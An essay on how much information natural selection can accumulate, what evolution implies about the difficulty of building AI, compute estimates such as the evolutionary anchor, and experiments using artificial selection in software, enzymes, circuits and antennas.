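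A simple argument seems to make the limit very strict. If two of a couple's 16 children survive, selection picks one in eight, which conveys three bits. If two of four survive, it conveys one bit. Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* concluded that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that computer simulations failed to support this, though it still describes some speed limit as probable.

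The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex makes a large difference to how fast a species gains information through selection. In his model, a genome has *G* binary digits, and its fitness is the number of digits that are correct. Each generation produces twice as many children as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive. Picking the top half of a bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the speed of progress depends on how much the children vary.

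Without sex, all new variation comes from mutation, which also does damage. Suppose three quarters of the genome's digits are already right. A random mutation then breaks a correct digit three times out of four and fixes a wrong one the fourth time, for an average loss of half a digit. With *M* mutations per child, mutation loses *M*/2 digits per generation, while selection gains about √*M* once the spread of fitness has stabilized. The net gain is largest at *M* = 1, where it is about half a digit per generation, however long the genome is.

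With sex, each child takes every digit at random from one parent or the other. This shuffling produces variation without lowering the average. If half the digits in a well-mixed population are right, fitness has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. For a genome of *G* = 10,000 digits that is 50, so the first round of selection gains about 0.8 × 50 = 40 digits. Later rounds gain somewhat less, about 31 at first, because selection uses up variation faster than shuffling restores it. By MacKay's formulas, such a population goes from half right to entirely right in about 250 generations, while one without sex needs about 10,000 generations. Since both end up with 10,000 bits, the average is about 40 bits per generation with sex and about one without.

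The number of deaths is the same with or without shuffling, but shuffling makes each death count slightly against every wrong digit the child carried, and lets the surviving good digits come together in later children. In *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins makes a similar point using communication theory, that sexual evolution has a much higher channel capacity, but using that capacity requires spreading the genetic code for a trait over many places.

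MacKay's result depends heavily on the assumption that fitness is a simple sum. With strong epistasis, shuffling two good genomes can easily produce a bad one. So √*G* is the rate for a very favourable problem, and nobody has shown that any real species achieves it.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit on how much information selection can add in one generation, which holds even when genes' effects on fitness don't simply add up. It measures information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. The gain is at most *kNC* bits, where *N* is the population size and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies. When selection is weak, *C* is roughly the variance of relative fitness divided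 by 2 ln 2, so a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01 could gain at most about 144 bits per generation.

Under weak selection, a unit of *C* can yield up to *N* bits, but under extremely strong selection it yields only one. Hledík and colleagues point out that older derivations ignored chance and so gave the figure for strong selection, which is why some earlier limits were so much stricter. Weak selection also efficiently maintains information that mutation would otherwise destroy. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic sites maintained 88 bits, though each site held less than a tenth of a bit.

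These differences matter for the evolution of human intelligence. If the human and chimpanzee lineages separated seven million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been about 280,000 generations since. Selection would have added 35 kilobytes of information on the human side at one bit per generation, or 3.5 megabytes at a hundred bits. Both figures are small, and we can't tell from the bounds which is closer.

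### A genome too small to list a brain

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and holds at most two bits, so the genome holds at most six billion bits, or about 700 megabytes. Much of the sequence is probably random. Peck and Waxman cite evidence that selection removes changes from at least 7% of the genome, which on a naive count gives 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They don't trust this count because in their model with maximal epistasis, selection ends up resisting changes at every site, even though it never shaped most of them. They instead propose measuring how much less uncertain we become about an organism's characteristics when we know the theory of natural selection as well as the fitness of each possible type.

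A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how much information it would take to list these connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so recording where every synapse leads would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. Recording the strength of each connection would take still more.

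The genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one, but a short recipe in it could still generate a very large structure, much as a short program can print a billion digits of pi. The genome's size therefore doesn't show that evolution specified a learner and left most of the content for it to learn, though this seems largely right for people, since nobody is born knowing French or long division. Zador emphasised such recipes, arguing that much of what animals do comes from wiring rules in the genome and that learning builds on that start. He pointed out that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. In his view, the small genome is a bottleneck that forces evolution to find rules general enough to be worth storing.

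On either reading, selection only had to produce genes for a brain that could learn most of what an adult knows from its surroundings, and brains gain information much faster than gene pools do. Even at one bit per letter, an ordinary book contains several hundred thousand bits, which is more than the human lineage would have gained since the split from chimpanzees at one bit per generation. Readers forget most of what a book contains, but they can read another within a week.

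### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats evolution as a kind of learning and defines precisely what it can learn. He treats an organism as a rule that maps circumstances to actions, and supposes that some ideal rule gives the best action in each circumstance. An organism's performance is its average agreement with the ideal, weighted by how often each circumstance arises. In each generation, mutation offers a limited number of variant rules, and selection keeps one that performs noticeably better, or one that performs about equally well if none does. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point, and if the generations, variants and experiences it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A requirement that doubles with every added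 digit grows too fast.

This makes evolution a learner that receives only total scores. An ordinary learner can examine a case it got wrong and work out why. Selection never uses that detail, because an organism's successes and failures are all combined into one number, the offspring it leaves. Valiant proved that some simple rules, such as "act only if all of these conditions hold", are still evolvable if every combination of conditions is equally common. He also proved that anything evolvable in his sense is learnable, but not the other way round.

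Parity is the standard example of something learnable but not evolvable. Somebody secretly chooses some of 20 binary digits, and the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of the chosen digits are ones. There are about a million possible choices. If all inputs are equally common, every wrong choice agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so a guess with 19 digits classified correctly scores no better than a guess with none. As with the all-or-nothing string, selection therefore can't favor partial progress. But a learner who sees individual cases with their answers can treat each one as a linear equation in 20 unknowns, and about 22 random cases are usually enough to find all 20.

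Valiant's original model leaves out sexual reproduction, and nobody knows an efficient way to do the parity trick once some of the answers are wrong. With correct answers, though, a student who has taken linear algebra can find the hidden digits in an afternoon, while selection on total scores could not find them in any reasonable number of generations.

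## What the history of life shows about producing intelligence

Natural selection acting on total scores can't solve the parity puzzle, but it produced students who can. Many writers on AI think this suggests that engineers can produce intelligence too. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He wrote that evolution and engineering both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine them, and that both have to build in stages because the search grows exponentially with the number of parts. He concluded that anything that evolved can't be impossibly difficult to design.

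Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first successes, aircraft far surpassed these animals. He blamed AI's slow progress on computers that were about a million times too slow, and thought machines might match human intelligence within a decade or so. They didn't, and the comparison with flight gave no reason to expect that they would, because an example in nature shows that something is possible but not how long people will need to copy it.

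Some of Moravec's colleagues doubted that speed was the obstacle. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) says there was "no guarantee" that the ideas of the time would be enough, even on machines a billion times faster. The note is filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory.

The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, we can probably do it within centuries. He supported the second by arguing that evolution worked without forethought, so people, who have some, should be faster. He also listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

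### Two arguments with a shared premise

The fullest examination is by Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, who found two different arguments in what people had been saying. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
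4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, in a reasonable time, as much selection as our ancestors went through. Programs that evolve by variation and selection should then reach comparable results.

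The third premise needs outside support, because the history of life contains no information about how good AI researchers are. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone who is optimistic enough about researchers doesn't need evidence from evolution, since clever people might solve even problems that blind search can't. Some evidence supports optimism about researchers. Carl Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that people managed and evolution didn't. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* reports a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that one hour of a graduate student's work can achieve things that evolution couldn't in a billion years.

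These examples don't quite support the premise. They show that some problems are hard for evolution and easy for people, whereas the premise requires that problems easy for evolution are never extremely difficult for people. A firefly, which nobody has yet built from raw chemicals, is a better test of the premise. Still, unlike a firefly, an intelligent program doesn't have to be built out of molecules.

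### Why our own existence tells us so little

The second premise doesn't follow from the first. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because the planets where it failed to evolve have nobody on them to look. This is an observation selection effect, and it means that we are equally likely to observe that intelligence evolved here in either case.

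Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were hard to evolve, most civilisations would find no animals that had it, so the bats and dolphins on Earth are evidence that it is fairly easy. If we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% of the planets with civilisations or on all of them, finding it on ours makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

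*Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) makes the same distinction, counting only steps outside our own ancestral line as evidence that a development was probable. It estimates that the observable universe probably contains no more than 10²⁴ planets. An event with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would almost certainly never happen on so few planets, so we could expect it only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. But the sceptics' argument also works with much less extreme odds. At one in 10²⁰, the observable universe would still contain about ten thousand civilisations, and any that concluded intelligence must be easy to produce would be wrong.

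Luck can also come from the environment. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to mass extinctions, which sometimes allow new kinds of animal to evolve. Anyone who studies fossils is bound to find a history of catastrophes that helped lead to her own existence.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

How much the selection effect matters depends on a dispute about probability that philosophers haven't settled. In Shulman and Bostrom's introductory example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The question is how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

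Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers there are. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails was 100 times as likely before you saw the room number, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number cancels this exactly, so the odds are even.

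Applied to evolution, self-sampling supports the sceptic. If we treat ourselves as a random pick from evolved civilisations, the intelligence in our past is no evidence of how hard it was to evolve, because every such civilisation has it in its past. Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the easy case. If intelligence evolves on most living planets, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as in the extreme hard case, so the easy case becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Even if all the other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepted self-indication should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

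Even self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, because it counts only observers who see what we see. We evolved late in the Earth's history and see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and everywhere, aliens might have settled the Earth before people could evolve. Self-indication therefore favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years.

This rule is difficult to trust because it reaches such confident conclusions about biology from so little biological evidence. It also implies that if you give any probability at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this implication. Those who reject it have to search the fossil record for evidence that doesn't depend on our having evolved.

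### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that everything needed for intelligence evolved once, in our ancestors, but not that it evolved in any other lineage. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, evolved similar traits. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

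Moravec had relied heavily on these cases. He described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus spends a long time probing the bowl and retreating to its lair, then comes out, wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. The brains also appear to have evolved separately. An octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet, and birds do their more complicated learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack.

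Given a worm with a few neurons, evolution on Earth seems to produce learning, memory and tool use fairly readily. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that this evidence is limited, because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Eyes evolved in many lineages and look very different, yet they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Every clever animal may likewise depend on some obscure trait that the common ancestor had by luck. The animals may also have shared good luck later. If the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs cleared the way for both clever birds and clever mammals, crows and elephants are not two separate pieces of evidence.

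Octopus intelligence may also be of a kind that can't develop to the human level. Chess programs beat everyone at chess, but nobody can turn one into a scientist by making it bigger, and a crow's brain could have the same limitation. Nothing else on Earth has reached the human level. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that estimates of the number of civilisations in space often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off, unlikely to recur even where complex brains exist. One reply is that the first technological species tends to prevent a second, as people did by occupying the niche and driving other species extinct, possibly including the other hominids. Most civilisations would then have no equals on their own planet, even if intelligence evolved easily. This would explain why Earth has no second example, but it isn't evidence that human-level intelligence evolves easily.

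### What the timing shows

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so people appeared about four fifths of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing counts against intelligence being very easy to evolve. Most civilisations would appear early if intelligence typically took a small fraction of that time to evolve, but if it typically took far longer than a planet lasts, the few civilisations that did arise could easily appear late, as ours did.

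The economist Robin Hanson used an analogy to explain what else the timing shows. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the easiest lock takes 0.01 hours, and the others take 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Nearly everyone runs out of time, and you hear only about those who succeed. In one successful run, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. You couldn't tell from those times that one lock is a hundred times harder than another. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same, because anyone who needed a typical time for the hardest lock has dropped out of the sample.

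Evolution may have had to pass through a sequence of such hard steps, each expected to take longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among planets that complete all *n* steps within a total time *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. If *t*/*T* is 0.8 and there are seven steps, the fraction is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as Hanson calculated. With twenty steps, about 1% of successful planets would be as early as ours, and with a hundred, about one in five billion. Our planet's timing fits four or five steps best, but only about twice as well as it fits one.

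This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the timing just as well as one with odds of one in a hundred. Where the steps occurred therefore matters a great deal to anyone trying to build an intelligent machine. Engineers already have computers, so they can ignore a lucky origin of life, but not a lucky step between apes and people. Under the model, more than one hard step between apes and people is very unlikely, because hard steps tend to be many hundreds of millions of years apart and our line separated from the chimpanzees' only about six million years ago. One step can easily be that recent, because observers appear as soon as the last step is complete.

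The model also leaves out some ways evolution can fail to produce intelligence. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly everywhere, but the first kind to appear fills every niche, and only a rare kind can evolve into a human brain. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, and the timing of evolution on the planets that did would not show how rare they were.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument", and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. That is fair, but in the same sentence Shulman and Bostrom also write that self-sampling offers only "a mixed picture and perhaps moderate support". Someone who rejects self-indication can still believe that a single very lucky step produced people, or that a much earlier one produced neurons that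 could scale.

### How much computation evolution used

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also needs enough computing power. MacKay's bound covers only how much information a population can absorb from selection. Shulman and Bostrom used neuron counts to estimate the computation needed to simulate the animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, which would have 10²⁴ neurons in total if each had as many as a fruit fly, 10⁵. Shulman and Bostrom raised the total to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running those neurons a billion times faster than in life, which takes as much computation as running 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed. The total computation then depends on how much detail each simulated neuron needs.

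| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, simplified | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neuron with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Their published range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a slip, since 10³¹ would mean simulating a neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting it strengthens their conclusion that a century of progress in hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and computers were getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate leads to about 10³¹ FLOPS, which is just about enough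 for the published lower end, but reaching the corrected one would take another twenty years.

They thought a sensible experimenter could do with much less. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. They guessed that avoiding this waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how much.

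Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) uses a similar estimate as one of six benchmarks for the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nuño Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes the calculation. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time, together performing about 10²⁵ FLOP every second. That comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds.

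This estimate is close to the corrected lower end of the earlier range, 3 × 10⁴¹, but the agreement is weak evidence because either figure could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which evolution did not have to simulate. Sempere was concerned about this omission, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of the computation required. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, and put the most weight on estimates from neural networks, with medians between about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

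Evolution's computation can also be estimated from energy. In a draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into computation. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at the efficiency of a whole body. I would not rely on these bounds.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, all the sunlight that reached the Earth in a billion years could power roughly 10⁴⁷ FLOP at that efficiency. The draft's figures can therefore account for only a tiny part of that energy.

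### What present systems reached with much less

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies don't always publish these numbers, so there may have been larger runs. Cotra's evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times as large. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the anchor in another twenty years, if there were enough money and electricity.

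Yet models trained with this much computation or less hold conversations, write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems. Whatever one thinks of their intelligence, nobody had to repeat evolution to build them. They need less computation partly because training a neural network uses each error to work out how every connection should change, rather than relying on total scores.

The training data also accounts for part of the reduction in compute, because the models learned from the writing of humans, whose intelligence evolution had already produced. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. At that rate, the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived performed about 10³⁵ FLOP of thought, 200 million times the compute used to train Grok 4, although very little of that thought went into writing anything down.

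A comment on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* proposes comparing a model's training with what one person learns in a lifetime instead of with evolution. Training then looks inefficient, because Grok 4 used about as much computation as 500 people do in thirty years. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts with random connections in a design that people chose. The lifetime comparison therefore somewhat understates how efficient training is, and the comparison with evolution somewhat overstates it.

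The ease of training models also doesn't support the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Even if the odds of people evolving had been one in 10²⁰, they would have left the same books, and a model would learn from them just as easily. But the forecast now depends less on that premise, because engineers can copy from the one planet where intelligence evolved without knowing how many planets it failed to evolve on.

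The amount of computation also isn't a good measure of what a system can do. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. If 10²⁶ FLOP can produce such different results depending on the method, then the 10⁴¹ FLOP of evolution, mostly from insects and worms, is weak evidence of how much computation intelligence requires.

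### The growth of hominid brains

The last few million years of human evolution are the basis for a separate argument about whether better brains keep bringing benefits. Early australopiths had brains of around 450 cubic centimetres, not much larger than a chimpanzee's. Modern human brains average about 1,350. In an essay for Edge, Moravec estimated that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian. Hominid brains therefore grew several times faster than his estimated rate.

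Brains use a lot of energy and take years to mature, so selection should stop enlarging them once further growth does more harm than good. Yudkowsky has argued that, since hominid brains kept growing, the growth must have remained beneficial overall, and that the later improvements don't seem to have taken evolution longer than the earlier ones. On this view, the returns to intelligence didn't drop sharply on the way to the human level, and it would be odd if they started to exactly there.

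The weak step is the inference from more offspring to more ability. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that once our ancestors had largely mastered predators and other natural dangers, their main rivals were other groups of people. Being slightly cleverer than the neighbours would then be an advantage, even if the extra cleverness achieved little else, much as trees in a forest keep growing taller to get the same sunlight. Brains could have kept growing even while each addition achieved less and less. They might also have grown because they became easier to supply with energy, for instance once cooking made food easier to digest, and not because they became more useful.

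Brain size is a poor guide to how species compare in ability. Moravec estimated that elephants' brains were about five times as large as ours and killer whales' seven times. Those figures are too high, but both animals do have much larger brains than people. He suspected that modern humans were not individually the most intelligent animals, and he credited human success to cumulative culture.

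## Experiments that put selection to work in laboratories and computers

We have only one history of life to study, and nobody would be here to study it if intelligence had not evolved. In a laboratory or computer, experimenters can run selection many times, count the failures, and change the rules to see what difference they make.

### Fifty runs of the same evolution

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for processing time. Each population began as 3,600 copies of one handwritten program that could copy itself and do nothing else. Fifteen of its 50 instructions handled the copying, and the other 35 had no effect. About one copy in five contained an error. Every new copy overwrote a program nearby, so the programs that copied themselves fastest left the most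 descendants.

A program could receive extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on numbers it read in. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logical instruction, "nand", which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. EQU requires at least five nands, plus other instructions that carry results from one to the next. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's speed and EQU multiplied it by 32, but an answer with any wrong digit brought no increase. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, calculated from the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

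| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU earned a reward, it never evolved in fifty runs, even though those populations tried more programs than the ones with all nine rewards, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. It may still have been possible, since fifty runs would all fail about one time in 22 even if each had a 6% chance of success. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, and a population that gets no reward for simpler functions has almost nothing to guide its search through them.

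The middle row combines 36 environments that each left out the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no particular simpler function was essential. The success rate was lower than with all nine rewards, but the difference is small enough that it may be due to chance.

Lenski and colleagues also traced the whole ancestry of one successful program. EQU first appeared after 111 steps in which a program differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 made the program fitter, 48 did not affect its fitness and 18 made it less fit. The step just before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and only two programs ever had this damaged version. Yet when the researchers repaired the damage in the first program that could perform EQU, EQU stopped working. A search that immediately discarded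 every harmful change would have lost this line at the first of its 18 harmful steps.

People still used fewer instructions. The researchers wrote an EQU program by hand in 19 instructions, whereas the evolved programs needed a median of 28 to perform the function. One evolved program seemed to need only 17, but some of its instructions could substitute for others, so removing them one at a time didn't reveal every instruction it used.

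Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had stacked the deck by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that this is precisely what evolutionary theory requires. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but it means that building something by trial and error requires a problem where partial success is rewarded, and in Avida people had decided what to reward. The steps also have to be small enough to happen by chance. In 19 of the 23 successful populations, a single mutation turned a program without EQU into one with it. Finally, selection has to be loose enough for a few worse variants to survive for a while, since they may lead to better ones.

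### Better enzymes

Chemists apply the same procedure to real molecules. In directed evolution, they copy the gene for a natural enzyme, introducing random errors, then have bacteria produce the variants and keep the ones that work best. One simple test is to grow colonies of the bacteria on a plate containing the substance the enzyme should break down. A clear ring appears around any colony whose enzyme works.

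According to *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation*, the first demonstration came in 1993. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer who later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, and a colleague evolved subtilisin E, an enzyme that digests proteins, to work in conditions it isn't exposed to in nature. The enzyme is a chain of 275 amino acids of 20 kinds, so there are 5,225 ways to change one of them and about 13.6 million ways to change two. Arnold and her colleague tested only about 4,000 variants, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so they had to build up improvements over successive rounds.

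Most of the useful mutations were in flexible loops on the enzyme's surface. Few were at the site where the reaction takes place, which is where someone designing a better enzyme from theory would probably have started. The mutations' effects didn't simply add up, which is early laboratory evidence of epistasis. In Peck and Waxman's model, the most extreme epistasis stops selection almost at once, so improving this enzyme must have been much easier than in that extreme case.

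Later experiments added DNA shuffling, which recombines pieces of several improved genes, roughly as sex does in MacKay's model. *Design of Stable α-Helical Peptides and Thermostable Proteins in Biotechnology and Biomedicine* lists some of the gains. One team used shuffling to make a heat-resistant subtilisin E that is 15 times as active at 37°C as the natural enzyme. Another put an esterase through five rounds of error-prone copying and one of shuffling. The resulting enzyme tolerated temperatures 10°C higher and was more active than the original at any temperature.

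These gains are measured against the natural enzyme, because there was no human design to compare them with. They don't show that six rounds in a laboratory do better than natural selection at what it was selecting for, since a bacterium may have no use for a faster or tougher enzyme and could even be worse off with one.

The experimenters got these results without being able to predict what a given sequence would do. Arnold (2021), in *Innovation by evolution*, describes the method as "circumventing our profound ignorance of how sequence encodes function". Her group has also evolved enzymes for reactions not known in biology, such as joining carbon to silicon and carbon to boron. But she says that some insight from chemistry went into this work, and directed evolution starts from existing enzymes. Those are products of nature, which she calls "by far the best engineer of all time" in her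 Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018).

### A circuit and an antenna

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex started without a working circuit and set out to evolve one that could distinguish between tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz. It had to output five volts for one tone and zero volts for the other. He used a chip whose cells can be rewired by software, and let selection choose the 1,800 bits that configured a corner of 100 cells. Many people thought the task was impossible. Timing was difficult because the circuit had no clock and a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

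Thompson's computer generated 50 random settings and tested each on the real chip by playing it ten half-second bursts of tone. Each setting's score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best setting went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of the higher-ranked settings, often combining material from two parents, with an average of 2.7 mutations each.

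None of the first 50 circuits could tell the tones apart. The best of them put out a constant five volts and scored highest only because of noise in the measurement. By generation 650, the output differed clearly between the tones, and after about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no errors. He stopped the run at generation 5,000, after 250,000 tests of five seconds each. The tests took about two weeks and covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

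Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, though he adds that a genius might prove him wrong. This is an expert's estimate that nobody tested. Unlike most commercial designs, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the laboratory had gone through during the experiment, but made mistakes when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened all the windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution took another 100 generations to produce a perfect circuit there.

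An antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5, a mission with three small satellites, allows a better comparison with human design. The mission's managers had hired a contractor, who produced a conventional antenna made of four helical wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved a competing design. Their program varied a list of instructions for building a wire, such as "go forward this far" and "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how strongly each antenna would transmit in every direction and how much power it would reflect back down the cable, and the program combined these into a score. The team describes the approach as replacing an engineer's search through a small number of designs with an automated search through millions.

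Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind 80%, and two evolved ones 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, against five for the contractor's. It looked like a bent paperclip, a shape few engineers would have drawn. Linden and colleagues were reporting on their own work, and the contractor's antenna was not necessarily the best an engineer could have made. Still, in a hardware test, an antenna produced by selection outperformed a paid professional's by a wide margin.

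The evolved antenna was also quick to replace. While the first one was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the satellites also needed to transmit straight up. The first design had four identical arms, and its symmetry left a dead spot in that direction. The engineers switched to a single arm, changed the scoring, and had a new prototype within a month. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, two separate programs, with different ways of describing and scoring designs, had each produced an original antenna good enough to build. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular set-up. The satellites launched in March 2006 with what Linden and colleagues call the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

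### When a language model proposes the changes

Random mutation works badly on ordinary software because most random changes to a program stop it from running. Avida avoids this problem by using a special programming language that tolerates errors. Another solution is to have a language model propose the changes. A model trained on a lot of code usually writes changes that leave the program able to run, and some of them contain a sensible idea.

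Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, made this approach well known. According to *ImprovEvolve* (2026), FunSearch evolves a single Python function that constructs the solution to a mathematical problem. One of its problems concerned cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, extends the method to whole blocks of code.

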